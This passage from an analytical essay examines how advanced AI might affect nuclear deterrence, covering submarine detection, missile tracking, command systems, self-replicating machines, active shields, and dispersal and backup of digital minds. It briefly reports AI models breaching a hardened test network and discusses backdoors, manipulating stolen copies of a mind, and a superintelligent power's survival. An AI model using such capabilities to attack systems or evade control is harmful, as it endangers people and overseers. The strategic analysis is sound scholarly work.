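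These assumptions favor the attacker because they leave out false alarms and resistance. Even so, finding all five within one day with 99 percent confidence would take about 3,900 attack submarines, and the US Navy has about 50.

Underwater drones could be much cheaper, but they have limited fuel and would have to hand over the pursuit to one another. Stefanick assumed they could signal across 10 kilometers, so the attacker would need one every 10 kilometers. Covering 10 million square kilometers of open ocean would take about 100,000 drones, plus more in transit and repair. If the drones could signal only 1 kilometer without revealing themselves, the attacker would need 10 million.

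### What AI adds to the search

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might create a "transparent ocean" and pinpoint mobile launchers. AI's most obvious use here is to combine weak signals from many sensors. China plans a network that would do this with satellites, buoys, underwater gliders and seabed sonar, according to UNITED24 Media's *China Builds Ocean-Wide Spy Network That Could Make US Submarines Visible*.

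Better software cannot recover information that the sensors never collected. Making a detector more sensitive produces more false alarms. If a network makes a million checks an hour and only 1 in 10,000 gives a false alarm, it still reports 100 nonexistent submarines an hour. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power.

Other ways of detecting submarines have limits too. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance falls with the cube of distance, so a detector that works at 1 kilometer would have to be 216 times as sensitive to work at 6 kilometers. Satellite radar can sometimes detect a submarine's wake at the surface, but the wake is very faint if the submarine is deep and slow. Lasers reach some way into the water, but clouds block them.

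*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined the main proposals for detecting submarines and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would improve detection. Sanchez expects that improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Ocean warming may also be making submarines harder to find. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is reducing the range of underwater sound detection in most of the areas it modeled.

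Others are less confident. ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warned that new detection methods might become impossible to counter. Asia Times reports a forecast by the engineer David Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also describes Chinese claims that a layered sensor network could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. But if 14 submarines each had an independent 5 percent chance of surviving, at least one would survive about half the time. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

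### Decoys and defended waters

The hiding side can also use AI and cheap drones. A drone can play a recording of a submarine to lure searchers away. Russia's Surrogat, an underwater drone designed partly for this purpose, has an advertised range of over 1,400 kilometers. Jamming can overwhelm sonar or feed false targets to a satellite's radar.

Defenders can also hunt the attack submarines that search for their missile submarines. Suppose an attack submarine enters defended waters with a 1 percent chance per day of finding its target, while the defender's sensors have a 3 percent chance per day of finding the intruder. The defender finds the intruder first about three times out of four. More seabed sensors improve the defender's odds, and they are easier to install and maintain near the defender's coast. This is a large part of why Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines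 more than it threatens them over the next 20 years.

The conclusion depends on the defender having time to respond. During the Cold War, the United States was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow straits. A sudden AI breakthrough could give one side a similar advantage. Such an advantage should end sooner if both powers have the same technology, though the first to deploy a new sensor might still have a brief opportunity to strike.

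### Tracking missile trucks

A missile truck is easier to see than a submarine, but an attacker has to know where it will be when the warhead lands. Suppose the truck can drive 60 kilometers per hour in any direction and a warhead destroys it from up to 3 kilometers away. If the attacker's last sighting is 30 minutes old at impact, the truck could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometers, which takes at least 100 warheads to cover. If the sighting is 10 minutes old, the attacker needs at least 12 warheads, and if it is 3 minutes old, one is enough.

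AI could therefore make a large difference by analyzing satellite images and intercepted signals faster. Winter-Levy thinks it could shrink the area an attacker must search or bomb by orders of magnitude. At maturity, a weapon that received updates in flight could follow the truck, so moving would give little protection unless the truck could also hide.

The defender has cheap ways to make its missile trucks harder to track and destroy. Lalwani cites work by Thomas MacDonald on countermeasures such as nets over roads and decoy vehicles. If each of 200 trucks has nine convincing decoys, the attacker has to track 2,000 vehicles. Faster trucks also help. Doubling their speed in the example quadruples the number of warheads the attacker needs. In a war, the defender could also destroy satellites to create gaps in coverage, although doing so in a crisis might start the war.

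### Cutting off the order to fire

Weapons that survive a first strike are useless if nobody can order their launch. Lalwani says the American command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some countries have bunkers about 700 meters underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking the most plausible threat to command systems, because even a short delay in ordering a launch might give an attacker time to destroy more launchers.

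Since that interview, AI models have broken into the AI Security Institute's hardened test network, which makes the threat more serious. Nuclear command networks are probably much better protected, and an attacker could not practice on them without risking discovery. Even verified software would not stop an attacker from jamming radio links or destroying antennas.

A country can arrange to retaliate without a final order. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed Britain. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be dead. Such arrangements make an attack on the command system less useful, but they increase the danger from a false alarm.

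### When one side's weapons become cheaper

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost has been the main obstacle to a disarming strike. A country with a large lead in AI might build radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors far more cheaply than its rival could build missiles. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of spending at two rocket companies Pimpale examined, and most of that paid for work AI might do.

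In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the advantage passes to the side with the interceptors. But this depends on AI lowering one country's costs more than the other's. If AI makes both weapons a hundred times cheaper for both countries, the missile still costs a tenth as much as the interceptor.

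Even perfect missile defense might not prevent retaliation. Winter-Levy points to Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo and to bombs that could be smuggled into a country in advance. Very accurate warheads may threaten deterrence more, because they could destroy silos with smaller explosions. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike with such warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken one moral restraint on attacking.

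### Gubrud's forecast for mature technology

Stefanick and Sanchez write about the next few decades. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Gubrud considered a more distant future, in which automated factories could produce vast numbers of tiny machines. He predicted that nothing as large as a Trident missile submarine could hide in waters full of miniature sensors unless its owner could keep the sensors out.

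The physical limits on long-range detection do not rule this out, because dense sensors would not need long range. About 10 million magnetic sensors, each with a range of 1 kilometer, could cover 10 million square kilometers. At 10 kilograms each, they would weigh 100,000 tonnes, about as much as one large aircraft carrier. Decoys would also have to be much better, since a recording that fools sonar 30 kilometers away would not fool a magnetic sensor close by.

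Powering so many sensors would be difficult, and the rival would try to destroy them. The rival could also replace its large submarines with many small vessels that each carry one weapon and are harder to find and less valuable as targets. But if both sides filled the sea with small weapons, Gubrud expected a strong first-strike advantage, because the opposing machines would be so close together that whoever attacked everywhere at once could destroy many before they responded.

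Gubrud also thought cheap construction would weaken deterrence by protecting people. Machines could dig enough deep, dispersed tunnels with their own air supplies to shelter a whole population, and transport could evacuate the cities within hours. Interceptors produced in almost any number could stop many of the remaining missiles. A government that expected most of its people to survive might think it could win a nuclear war.

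Gubrud recognized that an opponent could respond to cheap defenses by building more warheads. Countries had made about 125,000 since 1945, and he thought a state with American resources could make hundreds of thousands without any new technology. Automated factories might make millions, some designed to spread radiation that would disable delicate machines. Shelters would not protect farms and factories on the surface. Cheap defenses would therefore weaken deterrence most if arsenals stayed small.

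### What retaliation can deter

Two nuclear powers can deter each other from attacking even if neither can protect its cities. Each needs to protect only enough weapons to retaliate with more damage than an attacker would accept. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could be enough to deter an attack.

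Surviving weapons deter a first strike only if the attacker values what they can destroy. Suppose a first strike would gain the attacker 100 and ten of the victim's weapons would survive. If each can destroy a city worth 50 to the attacker, the expected loss is 500 and the strike isn't worthwhile. If the attacker has spread everything it values across thousands of sites worth 1 each, the expected loss is only 10 and the strike is worthwhile.

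A superintelligent power might fit the second description if it had no people to protect and kept copies of its minds and factories in many distant places. Its rival would need far more surviving weapons, or a different threat, to deter it. Past nuclear rivals offer little evidence about such a power, because their leaders had families, cities and governments they did not want to lose.

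## Self-replicating machines and active shields

Gubrud's forecast of oceans full of tiny sensors and weapons assumes molecular manufacturing, which means building objects by placing atoms, or small groups of atoms, in exact positions. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and called a machine that does this an assembler. An assembler could in principle build a copy of itself, and the copies could build more. A power could use assemblers to turn raw materials into weapons within hours. It could also release free-living replicators, which would feed on plants, soil or air and copy themselves in the open.

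### What laboratories can build now

Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, and the fastest bacteria do it in 15 to 20 minutes. But this doesn't show that engineers could build replicators from harder materials such as diamond, as Drexler envisioned. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed the question in about 2015 and found no scientific consensus. The review cites a US National Academy of Sciences report that found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not consider them a reliable forecast.

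Experiments have since demonstrated the basic step. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon chip, at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Each pair started attached to a "tool" molecule. The team moved the chip toward the molecule until the carbon bonded to the silicon, then pulled the chip away, breaking the carbon's bond to the tool. They made an X out of 18 carbon atoms and extended some pairs into chains of four. Success rates ranged from 84 to 97 percent, depending on the step. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, removed single silicon atoms instead. Their best tool succeeded in all 163 attempts, and they made structures by removing about ten atoms in a row.

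An assembler would be far more complex. Freitas (2000) estimates in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* that even a basic one would need about 70 million atoms, or 35 million steps if a machine placed them two at a time. At a success rate of 93 percent per step, only about one in 1,400 tries would complete even 100 steps without an error, so errors would have to become extremely rare or easy to correct.

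AI may speed up this work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. But a complete molecular factory is still a long-term goal, according to Ventura's *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026).

### Drexler's case for active shields

"Active shield" is Drexler's term for an automated defense that detects and destroys hostile machines without threatening anyone else. Drexler contrasted it with a fixed wall, which a large, organized attack could always breach. A shield against replicators would patrol like white blood cells. Drexler also applied the idea to nuclear missiles. An orbital system could be designed to fire only at mass launches, without being able to tell which country launched them, so no country could use it to attack.

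Drexler's main evidence was that living things already defend themselves this way. Cells use enzymes to cut up the DNA of invading viruses, and bodies use white blood cells to kill bacteria. These defenses still work after a billion years of conflict.

Defenders also fight on home ground, so they can prepare positions, learn the area in detail, store supplies and call for help, as the immune system does when it recognizes a germ. Drexler expected shields to have the same advantages because these advantages don't depend on any particular technology.

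Drexler imagined engineers and AI systems designing the shields together, testing them against replicators in sealed laboratories and later testing the best ones in space. If automated engineering ran a million times faster than human engineering, it could do a million years of work in one year. Drexler thought this might be enough to develop a reliable shield against every physically possible threat.

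No search could test every possible machine, because designers could arrange millions of atoms in too many ways. But a shield might not have to recognize each design. Every replicator has to take in material and give off heat, so a shield that looked for those signs could catch designs nobody had thought of. It would get much less warning of weapons that arrived already built.

### What Drexler conceded

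Drexler accepted that dangerous replicators would be possible before any shield against them existed. A dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Building a shield would also take assemblers, which would already make replicators possible. Drexler suggested measures that would delay other groups but not stop them, such as giving the public assemblers that could make only harmless products, and destroying the records of how engineers made the first assemblers.

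More importantly, Drexler conceded that if equally matched rivals all had replicating assemblers and kept trying to outbuild one another, nobody could easily say who would win. He avoided this problem in his case for shields by assuming that one power, or a group of allies, would develop assemblers first and gain an overwhelming military advantage. If the outcome of a race were in doubt, the leader would probably use that advantage to stop anyone else from catching up. Its shields would then work like a police force, facing only what an attacker could gather in secret rather than an attack backed by the resources of half a continent.

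Drexler also did not expect equal technology to keep the peace. In the past, a country could fall several years behind its rival and still keep a rough military balance, but with fast replicators or advanced AI, a delay of one day could be fatal. He compared balanced rivals to two frightened gunmen with their weapons drawn, either of whom can eliminate the threat by shooting first.

The argument from AI engineering also depends on one power being ahead. A million years of extra design work is a huge advantage if only the defender has it, but if both powers do, each shield faces weapons that took just as much work to design. Drexler's case therefore gives little reason to expect defense to win between two equal powers.

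### What immune systems prove

The immune system is good evidence that defense against replicators is possible. Molecular machines can find and destroy other molecular machines that copy themselves, even when both are made of the same materials and have evolved for the same length of time.

The immune system is much weaker evidence about the resources that defense requires. An infection usually begins with a small number of microbes in a body of trillions of cells, so the defender starts with far greater resources. No immune system has had to fight an invader as large as the body it protects, which would be a closer comparison to war between equal powers.

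Immune systems also fail often, as Drexler acknowledged. A species can survive a disease that kills most of its members if a few resistant survivors rebuild the population. A power with a single territory could not recover this way. A weapon could also be more lethal than natural diseases. Evolution rarely favors a microbe that quickly kills every host it can reach, because it soon runs out of hosts, but a weapon designer might want such a microbe.

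Invasive species show what can happen when a defender meets an attacker it did not evolve with. In the first half of the twentieth century, a fungus from Asia killed billions of American chestnut trees. Asian chestnuts are much more resistant, because they evolved alongside the fungus. Another fungus has wiped out dozens of amphibian species in recent decades as people carried it around the world. Drexler's biological examples involve defenses that were already well established, so they leave out cases like these.

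Extinctions are evidence against active shields mainly for the period of rapid invention, when either power might face a completely new kind of weapon. Such surprises should be rare at technological maturity.

### How fast replicators could spread

A shield has to respond before replicators become too numerous to stop. Freitas calculated several limits on how fast they could consume all living matter on Earth. If the wind carried them at 10 meters per second, they would take almost a month to spread around the world from a single release. An attacker could shorten this to about six hours by releasing them at 10,000 sites spread evenly over the planet.

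Waste heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases 100 megajoules, about as much as burning three liters of gasoline. If the replicators worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C, they would need about 20 months to consume all living matter. If they warmed it to an average of 27°C, they could grow freely until they had converted 0.001 percent of living matter, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. Freitas concluded that a watchful defender would have time to respond.

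Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that runaway replicators ("gray goo") might waste much less energy. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram was possible in theory, which by the same calculation would leave less than six hours. At technological maturity, heat might therefore give the defender very little warning.

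Airborne replicators could also multiply quickly. Freitas describes a kind that takes carbon from the air and energy from sunlight. Ignoring the time they need to spread, one such machine's descendants could block the sun in two days. Current instruments could detect a 1 percent dimming, but only 3.5 hours before full darkness. If better dust monitors could detect the replicators at a hundred-millionth of their final amount, the same formula gives about 14 hours of warning.

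Freitas proposed clearing the replicators from the air with a fleet of tiny machines that pull nets through it. Each sweep would take about 24 hours. The fleet could arrive late and still succeed, because once the replicators covered the sky, they would block one another's light and could no longer grow exponentially. They would then need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

Freitas also gives a formula for how many defending machines it takes to stop a population of replicators from growing. Their total mass must be at least

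(T / τ) × M

where M is the mass of the replicators, τ is the time a replicator takes to copy itself, and T is the time a defender takes to find and destroy one. If copying takes 100 seconds and destruction takes 10, the defender needs only a tenth of the attacker's mass. If the replicators hide so well that T rises to 1,000 seconds, the defender needs ten times the attacker's mass.

Freitas expected T to be much shorter than τ. Destroying a complex machine usually takes less work than building one, and replicators have to protect themselves while they multiply. Once the replicators stop multiplying and start to destroy things, the defender's advantages weaken, except for its advance preparations, which keep their full value.

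Finney pointed out that the two sides in Freitas's scenario have very different levels of technology. The defenders would use some 10²¹ machines to inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, while the replicators they were looking for would be less efficient than plants. Replicators that crude could appear long before such an advanced defense. Two powers at technological maturity would both have the best replicators and the best defenses, so this mismatch would disappear.

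### An arms race that doubles every 15 minutes

Drexler avoided predicting a race between equal powers, but Gubrud analyzed one in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud supposed that replicating machines might copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes, about as fast as the quickest bacteria. At that rate, a power that started building an hour before its rival would be four doublings ahead, a 16:1 advantage in forces.

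The table shows two powers that each start with 1 kilogram of replicators, one starting an hour after the other. Each has enough material to build about 1.1 billion tonnes of them.

| Time since the leader started | Leader's machines | Follower's machines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 kg | 1 kg | 16:1 |
| 5 hours | 1,050 tonnes | 66 tonnes | 16:1 |
| 10 hours | 1.1 billion tonnes | 69 million tonnes | 16:1 |
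| 10.5 hours | 1.1 billion tonnes | 275 million tonnes | 4:1 |
| 11 hours | 1.1 billion tonnes | 1.1 billion tonnes | 1:1 |

The leader keeps its advantage while both sides are growing, then loses it within an hour of running out of material. Gubrud thought an advantage of only a few to one might guarantee a successful first strike, so the leader would be tempted to attack before the follower caught up. Knowing this, either side might start building early and in secret.

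Real growth would probably be slower. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle 2004) notes that replicators would probably wear out, and that their owner might switch some to other work once it had enough. Energy would become scarce long before materials did. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, doubling 180,000 tonnes of machines in 15 minutes would take about 20 terawatts, roughly all the power the world now uses. If power could not increase further, growth would be linear instead of exponential, and starting an hour late would matter much less.

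### Why mixed forces invite surprise attack

Equal numbers of weapons would not make the two powers safe. Gubrud expected the weapons to mix in the oceans and near-Earth space, because nobody owns either place, and to be closer together as their numbers grew.

Suppose opposing machines are a meter apart and a weapon crosses that gap in a thousandth of a second. Light travels only 300 kilometers in that time, so machines on one side of an ocean could not warn those on the other before a simultaneous attack there was over. Underwater, a warning might have to travel as sound, which takes almost 7 seconds to cover 10 kilometers. An attacker can avoid these delays by sending its forces a coded order in advance to strike at the same moment.

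The victim could program each machine to fire back as soon as it detected an attack. Electronics can react in much less than a thousandth of a second, so a machine might fire before a slow projectile reached it. It could not do this against a laser, because the first sign of a laser beam arrives with the beam. Machines programmed to fire instantly could also start a war by mistake.

Clear borders reduce the danger by giving the defender time to respond. If each power kept its weapons on its own side, a missile traveling at 5 kilometers per second would take 200 seconds to reach a target 1,000 kilometers inside the border. A radio warning would cover the same distance in about three thousandths of a second. Those 200 seconds would be very little time for people but plenty for computers, and building more weapons would not shorten the time much further. Gubrud thought settlements far out in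 space would be safer still, because no first strike could reach them all in time.

Mixed forces create a first-strike advantage even if the cost ratio strongly favors defense. To prevent this, the two powers could agree in advance to divide the sea and space between them or keep weapons out of both. Gubrud recommended banning weapons in orbit as an early step.

### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

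Molecular manufacturing may not need machines that can survive in the open. Open Philanthropy distinguishes small mobile assemblers from nanofactories, and reports that Drexler considers the analysis of nanofactories more certain. A nanofactory would hold its molecular machinery in place and rely on outside supplies of chemicals, power and instructions, so it could not spread on its own. Drexler told the foundation that runaway replicators could arise only if someone deliberately designed them. Chris Phoenix, another researcher it interviewed, thought someone would probably try eventually.

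Free-living replicators might also be a poor weapon against a prepared enemy. They must carry equipment to break down whatever they feed on, while a factory-built weapon can devote all its weight to fighting.

Nanofactories would make accidents less likely, but they would not prevent an arms race, because one nanofactory could build another. Drexler estimated that such production systems could double in less than 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. Gubrud added that AI could cause a similar race even without molecular manufacturing, since a fully automated economy can build more of itself, though more slowly. The value of a head start depends heavily on the doubling time:

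| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-hour head start | Advantage from a one-day head start |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16:1 | Materials run out first |
| 2.8 hours | 1.3:1 | About 400:1 |
| 30 days | 1.001:1 | 1.02:1 |
| 1 year | 1.0001:1 | 1.002:1 |

Slower doubling also makes arms control easier. If a rival's forces doubled once a year, inspectors who visited every week would notice a buildup long before it became dangerous. If they doubled every 15 minutes, inspectors would have to watch continuously. Gubrud thought countries could verify a promise not to mass-produce weapons if they let one another monitor their territory, but he expected a weak agreement to collapse in a serious crisis.

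Large factories would be easier to find and bomb than scattered replicators, so they could increase the advantage of striking first. A power could reduce that advantage by building many small factories in different places.

### Surviving until defenses are ready

Even if defense has the advantage at maturity, both powers have to survive until then. Bostrom raised this problem in a mailing-list message, *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?* (1997). Drexler had told him that a stable situation with nanotechnology was possible. Bostrom tended to agree, but he warned that the only way to reach it might be to "tunnel" through an impossible region. In quantum physics, a particle can tunnel through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over. A civilization can't do this and would have to live through every stage on the way.

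Bostrom did not argue that this was likely. But if crude replicators came five years before working shields, as Drexler's and Finney's arguments suggest could happen, either power might destroy the other during those years, even if shields would have made the balance stable afterward.

Freitas and Merkle argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that banning the research to avoid this period would fail and would mainly slow responsible groups that were working on defenses. Drexler suggested that rivals could instead develop the technology together and share their tools and information. But he warned that, without careful planning, cooperation would give both sides fearsome weapons but no shield. The partners would have to finish the shields before either had enough replicators to attack.

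## Copies, backups and dispersal

A power that cannot stop every attack may still survive if no single attack can reach everything it needs. Digital minds have an advantage here because they are easy to back up. Today's AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Any suitable computer can run the model from a backup, so destroying one machine erases only what the model on it had learned since the last backup. Likewise, a power that has copied the design file for an interceptor or a chip factory does not lose the design when it loses a building.

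### What independent copies are worth

Suppose a power keeps a copy at each of N sites, and an attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of losing every copy is 0.9^N. Now add a 1 percent chance of a common-mode failure that destroys all the copies. The chance of total loss becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9^N

| Sites | Chance of losing every copy if sites fail independently | With a 1% common-mode failure added |
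|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 36% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.003% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 1% |

Going from 10 sites to 50 greatly reduces the risk in both columns. Beyond 100 sites, extra copies add almost no protection in the last column, because the risk there can never fall below 1 percent.

Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, worked on this problem for military communications. In *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962), he noted that a linear increase in spare parts can bring an exponential gain in reliability, provided the parts fail independently.

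The number of weapons needed to destroy a dispersed system depends on whether the attacker can see which targets have survived. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) considers an attack on 1,000 stations with 2,000 weapons, fired in two equal salvos. If each weapon has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, about 250 stations survive. An attacker that couldn't see which stations were still standing, and so fired at all of them each time, would need 17 salvos, or 17,000 weapons, to be 99 percent sure of destroying them all. If it could see the survivors and fire only at those, it would need about 2,000 weapons on average. Dispersal therefore protects a defender much better if the defender can hide the results of an attack.

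### One cause that destroys every copy

A Boeing 747 can fly fairly safely on one of its four engines. If each engine had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a flight, independently of the others, all four would fail on one flight in 10²⁰. But in 1982 all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped near Jakarta because the aircraft flew into a cloud of volcanic ash. The engines restarted only after it descended out of the cloud.

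Drexler made the case for redundancy with a suspension bridge that needs five cables to stay up. The web edition of *Engines of Creation* flags an error in the calculation, but fresh figures illustrate the principle. Suppose each cable has a 1 in 365 chance of breaking on any given day, and crews replace broken cables overnight. A bridge with only five cables lasts about 73 days on average. A sixth cable raises this to about 25 years, because two must now break on the same day. With ten cables, the average is about 31 billion years.

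No real bridge would last that long, because something other than a broken cable would destroy it first. If a ship brings the bridge down once every thousand years on average, extra cables can't raise its average lifespan above a thousand years.

Drexler proposed spreading out the spare parts and using independent designs. His example was connecting two islands reliably with two bridges of different designs, built some distance apart, plus a tunnel, a ferry and airports. He also described research in which several programmers wrote the same program independently, so that each answer could be decided by a vote among the versions. This multiplies the cost but keeps a bug in one version from determining the result.

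If a power splits its 100 sites between two designs, each with a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of losing everything falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. That figure assumes that the two designs' flaws are unrelated. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 with 27 separately written versions of one program and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would by chance. Some problems are harder than others, so separate designers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Two designs from the same AI could have even more in common.

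A power that wants a particular digital mind to survive can make copies of it, but every copy will share its weaknesses. A message that manipulates one copy will probably manipulate the rest, and a backdoor planted during training will be in all of them. A bridge can be backed up by one of a different design, because both get people across the water, but a mind of a different design would not be the same mind and may have different goals.

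### Networks without a center

Scattered sites can act together only if they can communicate. Baran simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations and counted a station as a survivor only if it was still connected to the largest surviving group. The main variable was the number of links. A network at redundancy level one has the fewest links that can connect every station, and a network at level three has three times as many.

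At level three, even very heavy attacks cut off few stations beyond those they destroyed, and further links added little. But each network had a breaking point, beyond which it fell apart quickly. A defender who has seen a network survive several attacks could therefore be wrong to expect it to survive a slightly larger one.

The result also depended on messages being able to take any route that was still open. Suppose instead that two stations are linked by three fixed routes, each passing through ten relay stations, and that each relay has an 80 percent chance of surviving. Each route then has an 11 percent chance of surviving, and the chance that at least one survives is 29 percent. Flexible routing does much better because it can join the surviving parts of different routes. Baran proposed automatic switches that would each learn the best routes from recent traffic, so the network would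 have no central control point for an enemy to destroy.

Baran's measure is strict for a power made up of digital minds. Unlike an isolated radio station, which is of little use, an isolated site with its own minds, power supply and factory could still rebuild or retaliate.

### Why a copy is not enough

A stored mind can do nothing without a computer, a power supply, and eventually factories to replace both. These are much harder to copy than data. Suppose each of 100 sites holds a copy but depends on its own power plant and chip store, both in other places, and that the copy, plant and store each have an independent 10 percent chance of surviving. Each site then has a 0.1 percent chance of keeping all three, and there is about a 90 percent chance that no site works. If each site instead keeps all three in one place, where they have a 10 percent chance of surviving together, the chance that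 no site works falls to 0.003 percent.

*Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate facilities meant to fail independently. In April, a second Bahrain zone went down and took the whole Bahrain region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by September AWS had given up on recovering data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones.

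AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. Storing copies in several Bahrain zones protected customers against a fire in one building, but they could still lose their data in a war that reached all of those zones.

In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Haranas (2026) reports that most customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. They could do this because AWS had working computers there. Replacing the damaged equipment will take far longer than restoring a file, and AWS does not plan to give its next update on Bahrain until early 2027.

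The Russian technology company Yandex had limited spare capacity when drones struck its data centers. An attack on October 8 shut down its center in Sasovo, one of five in Russia (Antoniuk, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, 2026). Yandex moved the center's work to other sites but warned that customers might not be able to add new capacity. The next day drones hit its largest center, in Kaluga, which had supplied most of its cloud capacity, according to h.ua's *Удар по дата-центру Яндекса в Калузі* (2026). Yandex said the strike had completely disabled several modules and that it could not yet say when the equipment would run again (Meduza, *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026). DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports a later attack on a center in Vladimir.

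Sasovo also housed two of the three supercomputers that trained YandexGPT, Yandex's AI model, according to *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (Kanchwala, 2026). A backup drive in a safe could preserve the finished model, but Yandex would still need supercomputers to train the next one.

Ukraine's internet providers were more dispersed. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) lists eight data centers in Kyiv that Russian attacks had damaged. The telecom company Datagroup kept serving customers from backup sites after a ballistic missile destroyed one of its sites on October 19. A presidential adviser said such strikes could not cut Ukraine off from the internet completely, although one had disconnected subscribers in three regions. An equal power with automated factories could attack on a far larger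 scale.

Chip production is more concentrated than data storage. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mainly in a few clusters along Taiwan's west coast. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. An attacker could therefore do lasting harm to the world's computing capacity without finding any data backups. A superintelligent power could build its chip factories in many places, but it would have to pay for each one, while copying the design would cost almost nothing.

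Recovery takes time even if some factories survive. If 1 percent of a power's industry survived and doubled every year, it would take about 6.6 years to return to its former size, or about 200 days if it doubled every 30 days. A rival with intact factories could keep its 100-to-1 lead as long as it grew equally fast.

### Theft, tampering and hostages

Every extra copy is also another target for thieves. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets at least one is 10 percent with 10 copies and 63 percent with 100.

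Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy run by software copies of human brains, treats theft of this kind as one of the main dangers for such minds. A thief could force a stolen copy to work, or interrogate it repeatedly from the same starting point until some approach succeeded. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom stress how quickly anyone with enough hardware could copy a digital mind. A thief with that hardware could therefore turn one stolen copy into a million captives.

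Theft also makes common-mode failure more likely. An attacker who holds a copy of a rival's mind can privately test millions of messages on it until one makes it surrender or shut down. The same message may then work on every other copy. Dispersal does not protect against this, and the rival may not know about the theft. The rival could limit the danger by giving its copies different experiences or changing them regularly, but then they would be less exact backups.

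Tampering can be worse than destruction, because the owner may restore a system from the altered copy. Comparing several copies exposes a change in one of them, and Drexler suggested that machines could use such comparisons to correct errors in their own instructions. A short digital fingerprint, computed from the original file and stored separately, also exposes changes. Neither check helps if the attacker altered the original before anyone copied it.

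Secret sharing reduces the risk of theft by splitting a file so that no single site holds anything useful. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose a power wants any three of five sites to be able to recover the number 42. It chooses a random curve that has the value 42 at x = 0, such as

f(x) = 42 + 3x + 2x²

It then gives each site one point on the curve, with values of 47, 56, 69, 86 and 107 for x = 1 to x = 5. Any three points determine the curve, so any three sites can recover the secret. For instance, the first three can compute it as 3 × 47 − 3 × 56 + 69 = 42. Two points are not enough, because they fit a different curve for every possible secret. Practical versions use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

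The drawback is that one surviving site is no longer enough to preserve the secret. The table compares five full copies with a three-of-five scheme, assuming that sites fail independently.

| | Five full copies | Three-of-five sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Thief has a 10% chance of success at each site | 41% chance of losing the secret to the thief | 0.9% |
| Attack has a 10% chance of destroying each site | 0.001% chance of losing the data | 0.9% |
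| Attack has a 90% chance of destroying each site | 59% | 99% |

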